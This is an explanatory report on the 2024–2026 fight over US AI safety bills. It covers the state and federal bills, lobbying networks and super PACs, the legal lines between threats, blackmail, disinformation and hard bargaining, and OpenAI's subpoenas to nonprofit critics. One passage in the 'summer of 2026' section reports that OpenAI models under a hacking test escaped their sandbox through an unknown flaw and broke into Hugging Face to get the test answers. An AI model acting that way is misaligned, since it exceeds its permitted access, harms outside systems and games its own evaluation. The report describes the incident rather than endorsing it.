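# Threats, blackmail and disinformation aimed at blocking AI safety regulation: evidence and responses

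## The AI safety bills and the groups that fight over them

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that would require developers of the most capable AI systems to test for, disclose or limit severe risks. By the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted one, and Congress was still debating its own. People who write or campaign for these bills have complained of subpoenas, political retaliation, fake news sites, hidden paid campaigns and false claims about what the bills contain. Their opponents have complained mostly of scaremongering. Some of these complaints are well documented and others are guesswork. They all arose during a fairly ordinary legislative fight that involved lobbyists, large donors and a good deal of honest disagreement.

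### The bills

The fight began in earnest with California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. It would have made developers test whether their most powerful models could help someone attack infrastructure, cause mass casualties or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also have protected whistleblowers inside the companies. The restrictions would have covered only systems that cost more than $100 million to train or used more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost when the danger depended on how people used them.

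Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing severe risks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which compares the state laws, notes that SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, came from Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed a negotiated amendment that brought it closer to California's law. Most of the other bills use definitions similar to its final ones. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), a "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed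 by 26 zeros), and a "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

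New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state has already opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, which no other state requires. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it carries penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Most of the duties, including the audits, do not start until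 January 1, 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

Utah's HB 286 is the failure in the group, and a Republican wrote it. Representative Doug Fiefia, who once worked at Google, wanted large developers to publish safety plans, plus child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors could reach. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. The White House then sent legislators a memo opposing it, and days later the House majority leader moved to put it on hold, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). It never got a final vote. (Several later news stories have the bill dying in the state Senate. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists it in the House file for bills not passed, as of March 6, 2026.)

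In Congress, the dispute is largely over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state AI laws by statute, but senators rejected a broad preemption proposal 99–1. A president cannot preempt state laws alone, and President Trump's later executive order, issued in December 2025, instead told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some federal money from states that have them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) records objections from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor.

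In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a bargain. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits by licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), states would in exchange have lost the power, for three years, to regulate how companies build AI, though they could still regulate how people use it. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed this limit on state power.

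Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. One clause would bar states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Those requirements make up most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. By December Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Other members of Congress proposed a mandatory shutdown mechanism for advanced systems (the AI Kill Switch Act) and a ban on "superintelligence". None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026.

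### Who is fighting

The AI companies are divided. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both backed the Illinois law. But OpenAI's president is among the biggest donors to the main group opposing state AI laws, while Anthropic has funded the other side. Export rules matter a great deal to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

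Two investors matter as much as the developers. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI. Y Combinator is an incubator, which funds and coaches very young companies in return for shares. It circulated a letter against SB 1047 that more than 130 startup founders signed. Wiener disputed the letter's claim about jailing developers.

The advocates for regulation include Encode, a youth-led nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their public promises. OpenAI later sent both groups subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony. In an American civil lawsuit, lawyers for either side can usually issue a subpoena without asking a judge, even to people who have nothing to do with the suit. The recipient must comply or ask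 a court to narrow or cancel it.

Most of the campaign money moves through super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups, and political networks tend to have both. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on policy and generally need not name its donors publicly.

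Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks, is a super PAC that launched in August 2025 and favors light regulation under a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, as Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports. Election filings show that by the end of 2025 it had given $500,000 to Build American AI, its 501(c)(4) sister organization. Outsiders cannot tell whether any AI company or executive also gave directly to Build American AI, as Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out.

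The rival network, Public First, is structured the same way. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with two allied super PACs, one for each party. It wants more disclosure from AI companies and export controls on chips, and it opposes preemption unless a strong federal standard comes with it, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It had raised more than $80 million by June 30, 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift may be used to influence elections. That restriction probably does less than it seems to, since having $40 million for public education lets the group spend more of its other money on campaigns. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief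 executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million of his own money. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats across the 2026 cycle.

### The summer of 2026

On July 21, two weeks after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share AI models and code. The incident gave legislators a concrete case to argue about. OpenAI had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could hack, and had deliberately lowered their safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them.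 Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

The attack met the conduct part of the RAISE Act's definition because no human directed it, but no reported harm came close to the $1 billion threshold. Each side could therefore use it to support its position. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, called it "a warning shot to us all" and asked the leading companies to negotiate a pace of development that outsiders could verify. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety would come from openness and from giving every defender broad access to AI, which is closer to what SB 1047's critics had been arguing.

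On September 12, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the technology.

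Trump answered two days later by calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports both replies and describes the bills then under consideration. These bills differ in kind from the state laws, which mostly make companies publish documents and report accidents. The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk", which could hurt the company much more than a reporting deadline would.

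The parties did not divide cleanly either. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, called that same week for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports at the federal level, according to *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026).

### Why opponents object

Some of the opposition is in good faith. The thresholds exempt nearly every startup, so the founders who opposed SB 1047 had to argue that it would harm them indirectly. Many startups build on open-source models, which larger companies release for free. Meta, which releases such models, said developers would be less likely to release them if they feared being held responsible for what strangers did with the code. This argument was stronger against SB 1047, which had liability provisions, than it is against the later disclosure laws.

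TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, had a different complaint about the Illinois audits. It told legislators that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" with no national standard to guide them. Didech replied that specialist firms and the big accounting companies could already do the work. The legislature kept the audits but delayed their start by a year.

The most common objection in Washington is that state rules conflict. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of a "patchwork" that could disrupt innovation at a critical time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 145. Those totals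 include bills on chatbots, hiring software and much else. For frontier models, the conflict is real but rather small. Three state laws use the same thresholds but set different reporting deadlines, and only one requires an audit. A company could resolve most of the conflict by following the strictest rule everywhere, and the Illinois sponsors were counting on that. They estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

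Opponents of state AI regulation also cite competition with China. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open-source models from abroad, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. The White House argues more broadly that state regulation slows the country down in a race it has to win. Anthropic also worries about China, but concludes that Washington should tighten export controls on chips.

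Finally, some opponents doubted that the risks were real, or real yet. Newsom warned in 2024 against chasing "a shiny object". Pioneers of the field were divided over SB 1047, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supporting it and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposing it. The best evidence that such doubts could be sincere comes from Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had not made much sense to him in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). A California legislator could likewise have reasonably wanted more evidence a year later.

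## How threats, blackmail and disinformation differ from ordinary lobbying

A lobbyist's job is to put pressure on legislators. Telling a state senator that her AI safety bill is unworkable, unpopular and likely to lose her the next election may be rude, but it isn't wrong. People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation use "threat", "blackmail" and "disinformation" for a wide range of conduct, some criminal and some routine. Criminal law covers threats and blackmail in some detail but barely covers false claims about a bill.

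### Threats and warnings

Someone who makes a threat says that harm will follow unless the person addressed does or stops doing something, and proposes to cause that harm. A warning can use the same words, but the speaker is predicting what other people or events will do. Ion Stoica's prediction about foreign open-source models was a warning, since he had no control over the outcome. Meta's remark that developers would be less likely to release open models is harder to classify, because Meta was one of the developers and a prediction about one's own behavior is often a politely worded threat.

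Most threats in politics are lawful. Any citizen may threaten a legislator with "Vote for this and I will never support you again." The criminal law on "true threats" covers only threats of violence, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a Colorado singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Some messages were banal, some suggested he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and canceled some performances. Colorado convicted him under a test that required only that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening.

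The Court threw out the conviction because that test ignored what Counterman himself understood. A prosecutor now has to prove that the statement was a true threat and that the speaker was at least reckless. A true threat is a serious expression that the speaker intends to commit unlawful violence. This depends on what the words convey to the person who receives them, so jokes and exaggeration do not count (the Court's example is "I am going to kill you for showing up late"). A speaker is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial risk that others will take his words as threatening violence. The prosecutor need not show that he wanted to frighten anyone. The Court required some proof of the speaker's state of mind because people who are unsure where the legal line falls might otherwise keep quiet about things they have a right to say.

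Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought recklessness was enough for a stalking case like this one, but she objected to making it the rule for all threats. In her separate opinion, which FindLaw prints with the Court's, she worried that juries could easily misread heated political speech, particularly angry hyperbole posted online by someone with unpopular views. Legislators who sponsor controversial bills receive plenty of such speech. "You'll pay for this in November" refers to an election, but "You'll pay for this, and I know where your children go to school" probably doesn't, and a sender who realized how the second message would sound could well be guilty.

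Intimidation is conduct that would make a reasonable person afraid to speak or legislate, even if nobody states a threat. The term describes the effect of the conduct, much like the reasonable-person test that the Court found insufficient for a conviction. A critic can therefore call a tactic intimidating without showing that anyone intended it to be, and plenty of intimidating conduct is legal. A lawyer's letter can frighten a three-person nonprofit even if the lawyer only wants documents. To show that the sender acted improperly, a critic needs evidence of purpose, which the two sides usually dispute.

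### Blackmail and hard bargaining

Blackmail means demanding something of value, or an official act, under threat of exposure or another wrongful harm. Politicians also use the word loosely for any hard bargain, as some in Europe have done over Washington's pressure on the EU's digital rules, but the legal meaning is narrower. Section 518 of the California Penal Code, which calls the offense extortion, covers obtaining property, anything else of value, or "an official act of a public officer" through "a wrongful use of force or fear". A legislator's vote is presumably such an act, so someone who frightens a California senator into voting against a bill could commit extortion without receiving any money.

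Section 519 lists the threats that can create the fear required for extortion: to injure someone or their property unlawfully, to accuse the target or a relative of a crime, to expose a secret or a disgrace, or to report someone's immigration status. Hard bargainers instead play on the fear of losing an election, a donor or a large employer in one's district, none of which is on the list.

In some other states, the blackmail statute applies only to someone who is after the target's property, according to *Competing Theories of Blackmail* (Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, 2010). Such a statute would not cover a demand for a vote, though bribery or coercion laws might. New York's broad coercion law forbids using the fear of exposure, even of a true secret, to make people do something they may lawfully refuse to do or to stop them from doing something lawful.

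Threatening to expose a true secret can be a crime even when exposing the secret and making the demand are each lawful. Legal scholars call this the paradox of blackmail. *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox* (Levy, 2007) gives the standard example, in which a man has photographs proving that another man is having an affair. He may lawfully send them to the other man's wife, and he may lawfully ask the other man for $1,000, but he commits a crime if he threatens to send the photographs unless he is paid. Levy notes that the blackmailer could demand legislation instead of money.

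Berman (2011) explains in *Blackmail* that a threat is ordinarily as permissible as the thing threatened. Threatening to do something permitted is then bargaining, and threatening to do something forbidden is extortion. Blackmail, in Berman's sense, is the exception: a forbidden threat to do something permitted. (California's statute uses "extortion" for both extortion and blackmail.) Without this exception, a lobbyist's threat to reveal a senator's affair would be no worse than a threat to support her opponent, so anyone who thinks the two differ needs to explain how.

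James Lindgren, a law professor, argued that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. A wife has an interest in knowing about her husband's affair, and a blackmailer who threatens to tell her uses that interest for his own gain. If the secret is a crime, the leverage belongs to the police and the public. A donor who threatens to stop giving is using his own money, so on Lindgren's view there is nothing to punish. This seems to be the most useful account of blackmail for politics, because it depends on whose leverage the speaker is using and not on how frightened the legislator feels.

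The philosopher Joel Feinberg took the paradox more seriously and argued that the law should punish a threat or an offer only if it would breach a duty that the law could properly impose. On his view, offering to hide a crime in return for money is blackmail because there is a civic duty to report the crime. But a person who knows about an affair has no legal duty either to reveal it or to keep quiet, so Feinberg concluded that threatening to reveal it should not be a crime. His position is consistent, but it would legalize the kind of blackmail that most people think of first.

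Scholars have offered many other answers. Berman and Leo Katz look at whether it would be wrong to carry out the threat, and Berman treats the demand for money as evidence of a bad motive. George Fletcher stresses domination, since a blackmailer who still knows the secret can always demand more. Levy compares blackmail with stalking, because both put the victim in great fear. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, argues that some truly paradoxical cases remain, and that legislators still punish them because they misapply a sound intuition about people who act in order to cause harm.

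Robinson and his colleagues tested several of these theories by asking ordinary people whether the characters in eleven short stories should be criminally liable. Ten stories produced a clear answer. The Model Penal Code, a template many state legislatures have borrowed from, matched all ten. Berman's theory matched nine, Lindgren's eight, Feinberg's seven and Fletcher's six. This is evidence of what people believe, not of which theory is right, but it is relevant because most of the theorists had claimed to be describing shared intuitions.

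In two of the stories, an applicant to a police force finds out that another applicant cheated. People wanted to punish the applicant who found out if he demanded money for his silence, but not if he demanded that the cheat withdraw. The Model Penal Code makes the same distinction. It exempts someone who believes the secret is true and demands only something reasonably related to it, such as putting right the wrong. Under that rule, a campaigner who knew that a legislator was hiding AI shares could probably threaten to tell a newspaper unless she disclosed them, but he could not use the same threat to make her vote for his bill.

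The puzzle is also easier when the target holds public office. Berman points out that a proposal can be wrong because of the demand as well as the threat. A private citizen may hand over $1,000 if he likes, but a legislator may not sell her vote for a personal benefit, which includes silence about her affair. Even someone who agrees with Feinberg about ordinary adultery cases could object to this one.

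### False claims and hidden speakers

Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whether or not the speaker believes it. Suppose a founder tells her state senator that Illinois's new law will force her ten-person company to hire an auditor. She is wrong, because her company's revenue is far below the law's threshold, but she may have read a bad summary. Disinformation is a false or misleading claim spread by someone who knows it is false, or who hides the speaker's identity in order to deceive. If the senator's staff send the founder the text of the law and she keeps repeating the claim, it becomes hard to call it an error.

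Defamation law offers a rough standard for telling disinformation from ordinary lobbying. The U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *Counterman* that a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The standard is useful for judging honesty, but it rarely gives a bill's author grounds to sue, because defamation law protects the reputations of people, not bills. The First Amendment also protects much false political speech, so a lie about a bill is often legal.

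Spin is the selective use of true facts. A lobbyist who mentions Illinois's $3 million penalties but leaves out the revenue threshold is spinning. If he does this in a leaflet for small-business owners, who will naturally assume the penalties apply to them, the leaflet is misleading and hardly differs from misinformation. Predictions are harder to judge. Nobody could know in 2024 whether SB 1047 would drive developers out of California, so a person who said it would was lying only if he privately believed otherwise.

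Astroturfing means making a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous public support. One common tool is the sockpuppet, an online account that someone with a hidden interest runs under an invented identity. Payment alone does not make a campaign astroturf. Unions, companies and charities all pay organizers and write letters for their supporters to sign. Y Combinator organized the founders' letter against SB 1047, but real founders signed it and Y Combinator did not hide its part. It would have been astroturfing if Y Combinator had invented the founders or paid someone to pose as an independent founders' movement, even if every sentence about the bill was true.

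Secrecy alone does not set a tactic apart from ordinary lobbying. An employee of an AI company who writes anonymously to a legislator to protect her job hides her name but does not pretend to be someone else. A 501(c)(4) group that runs advertisements under its own name and keeps its donors private is harder to classify, because viewers know which group is speaking but may not know who funds it.

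### Four questions and three invented cases

These distinctions reduce to four questions:

1. Does the speaker make a harm conditional on a political act, such as a vote?
2. Is the harm wrongful, either in itself or as a way of getting that act?
3. Is a factual claim false, and does the speaker know it?
4. Is the speaker hiding who they are or who is paying them?

A speaker who describes a harm without making it conditional on a vote is criticizing or warning. Making it conditional is hard bargaining if both the harm and its use as leverage are lawful, and extortion or blackmail if either is wrongful. For example, revealing a legislator's secret may be lawful, but threatening to reveal it to obtain a vote is not. Lying and concealing who is behind a campaign are separate issues from making threats, since a blackmailer may be truthful and a fake grassroots campaign may threaten nobody.

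A donor who tells a legislator that he will fund her opponent unless she drops her AI safety bill is bargaining hard. He makes the harm conditional on a political act, but supporting a candidate is lawful and he is spending his own money. Fletcher's theory makes this look worse because the donor can return with a new demand every session, but that theory also did worst in the survey. An explicit promise to fund the legislator's own campaign in return for her vote can be bribery, even though it puts fairly similar pressure on her. The answer to the fourth question depends on whether the donor gives openly through a super PAC or privately through a 501(c)(4) group.

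Now suppose a lobbyist tells the same legislator, "I'd hate for your husband to hear about the conference in San Diego. Anyway, we're hoping you'll reconsider the bill." She did have an affair there. Everything he has said is true and he is not hiding, so the last two questions don't identify a problem. But he has threatened to expose a secret, which section 519 covers, in order to obtain an official act, which section 518 covers. If she gives in, this is extortion in California, and if she refuses, it is probably attempted extortion. Proving that the affair happened would not help him. Having only hinted might, because a prosecutor would have to show that the two sentences were connected, and a careful lobbyist could claim that he was making conversation.

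The third case is a company that says it will leave the state if the bill passes. It may lawfully move, so the statement is hard bargaining if it is sincere. Sincerity matters more here than in the other cases. A company with no plan to leave is bluffing, and if it tells the public that the bill would *force* it to leave, it is also making a factual claim that it may know to be false. Legislators can test the company's statement by asking whether it would close its offices or stop selling its product in the state, and which part of the bill would make it do so. If the company then pays for a "local workers' coalition" that delivers the same message without disclosing the payment, it has added astroturfing to a lawful threat.

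### Whether anyone has blackmailed a legislator over AI

By early December 2026, no confirmed case of blackmail in the strict sense had come to light in AI policy. There was no known prosecution, and no established public account of anyone trying to change a legislator's vote on an AI bill by threatening to reveal her secret or do her some other wrongful harm.

An absence of reported blackmail is weaker evidence that none occurred than it seems. Verdict's *What's Wrong with Blackmail?* (2019) points out that blackmail works because victims would rather comply than see the threat carried out, so they seldom go to the authorities. If a legislator gave in, the only trace would be a changed vote and a plausible excuse. Still, opponents who can lawfully put more than $100 million into a super PAC have little reason to risk prison over a state bill, so it seems more likely than not that blackmail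 in the strict sense has been rare or absent.

The closest case on record happened in public. President Trump's executive order put federal money for expanding broadband at risk. In Louisiana, six legislators from both parties then shelved seven of nearly 20 AI bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). One of them, the Democratic senator Jay Luneau, cited the risk to the state's funding as a reason for dropping his bill on AI in health insurance decisions. The dropped bills dealt with matters such as hiring, medical treatment and children's use of chatbots, not with catastrophic risk.

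The answer to the first question is clearly yes. The second is harder, because it depends on whether a president may lawfully attach that condition to the money. But the threat involved no secret and no hidden speaker, and cutting a state's grant is very different from exposing a senator's private life. The legislators also faced other pressure. Some of them said the governor's office had asked them to pull their bills, and the Senate president had heard worries about disrupting industries that already use AI. Five other lawmakers, again from both parties, said they would carry on with at least six bills.

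## Subpoenas served on critics, and the limits courts set

The best-documented complaint of intimidation in the fight over AI safety bills concerns subpoenas, which are a lawful tool. In 2025, OpenAI sent them to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One of these, Encode, was campaigning for SB 53, which California legislators were still debating. The recipients called the subpoenas intimidation, and OpenAI called them routine fact-finding. Both sides have made enough of the paperwork public for an outsider to check much of what they say.

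### The lawsuit and the demands

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. He later sued, accusing its leaders of turning a charity into a moneymaking business, according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* (2026). By then he ran a competitor, xAI. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a "relentless" campaign to bring the company down and called his offer of about $97 billion for the company a sham. That August, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland let the counterclaims go ahead, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

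OpenAI suspected that Musk had allies and asked Meta for documents about his bid. Meta objected that the request was "overly burdensome" and that Meta had never joined the bid (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also looked at nonprofits that opposed its plan to become a for-profit company. Besides Encode and The Midas Project, it subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

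Encode had filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider to the case, that supported some of Musk's arguments. In early August OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, recounts. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin kept most of the details to himself until Newsom had signed SB 53. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he hadn't wanted the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. On October 10 he published his account on X. (A fake reporter later wrote to him too.)

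OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded by releasing the list of nine document requests, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, a post very critical of the company. The wording ("You or ENCODE") suggests the list comes from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally. In five of the requests, OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or his companies had helped found Encode, funded it, coordinated its advocacy about OpenAI, communicated with it about OpenAI or the lawsuit, or been involved in an open letter about the restructuring. Two of the five also cover Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerns Musk's bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI.

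The other three requests go well beyond Musk. OpenAI asked for documents showing all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution. It also asked for everything about OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to them, and for all documents and communications concerning SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any that showed Musk's involvement.

None of the nine mentions legislators or former employees. But an advocate's emails to a senator's staff about SB 53 are communications concerning SB 53, and an advocate's texts with a former employee about the restructuring are communications about OpenAI's governance. Calvin was therefore right that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, though he was describing the effect of the wording, not quoting it.

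Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, was in California on August 19 when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the organization. He had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI, and organized an open letter about its restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed.

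OpenAI asked Johnston about Musk and Meta. It also asked for all of Midas's funding sources, and for everything Midas had on OpenAI's governance and structure and on possible investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. It did not ask about SB 53. Johnston said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of the former employees had talked to him in confidence.

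The request to LASST looks more like the one about SB 53. OpenAI reportedly asked for all documents and communications about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before, and about AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

### OpenAI's account

Kwon replied to Calvin on the day of his post. He wrote that Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode, which he said had not fully disclosed its funding, had been one of the first outsiders to file in support of Musk. Kwon found it strange that a safety organization would side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He argued that anyone who gets involved in a lawsuit should expect a subpoena, and that receiving one carries no penalty and implies no fault.

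He also denied that the subpoena was about regulation, writing that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only offered comments on harmonizing it with other standards. This is accurate only in a narrow sense. While negotiations on the bill continued, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already joined the EU code, so it was asking for a way to avoid the bill's main duties.

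Kwon wrote that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor for the visit to Calvin's home, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin has described the visit as a surprise. Either way, home delivery by itself means little, since lawyers normally try to hand a subpoena to the person it names. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's side tried 11 times to hand a subpoena to a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a judge let them use Federal Express.

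Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had been blunter in September, saying that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them" and that their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars. It is reasonable to ask who funds people who want to influence a law, but some of the evidence behind the suspicion was flimsy. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI linked CANI to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street's old name.

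Johnston then asked how any of this applied to him, since neither he nor Midas had taken part in the Musk case. Kwon answered that several organizations, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned on Musk's side of the restructuring after he sued. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston replied that Midas was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. Nineteen months earlier was March 2024, just after Musk filed his first suit, so Kwon had the date about right. It was thin evidence of a connection, though, and Midas had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. ("If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," Johnston told Field.)

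Kwon also argued that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents on a subject, and that the two sides then negotiate the request down.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", speaking in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him using what was already public and should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of the company's work but criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work".

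### What became of the demands

Encode objected in writing and said it would hand over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never answered. Kwon described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers, in which Encode's lawyer said some of the material did not exist and refused to provide the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote, referring to the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties collect evidence. Neither man mentioned OpenAI asking a judge to enforce the subpoena, and Kwon's remark suggests the company did not pursue it further. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for.

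A judge did criticize OpenAI's discovery, though in a dispute with Musk. In August 2025, Musk's lawyers complained of "expansive discovery" about his bid for OpenAI. OpenAI answered that its requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years" (Malay Mail, 2025). A judge who had earlier allowed some of this discovery said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". By August 29, a magistrate judge had postponed discovery about the bid and any part Meta and Zuckerberg had in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

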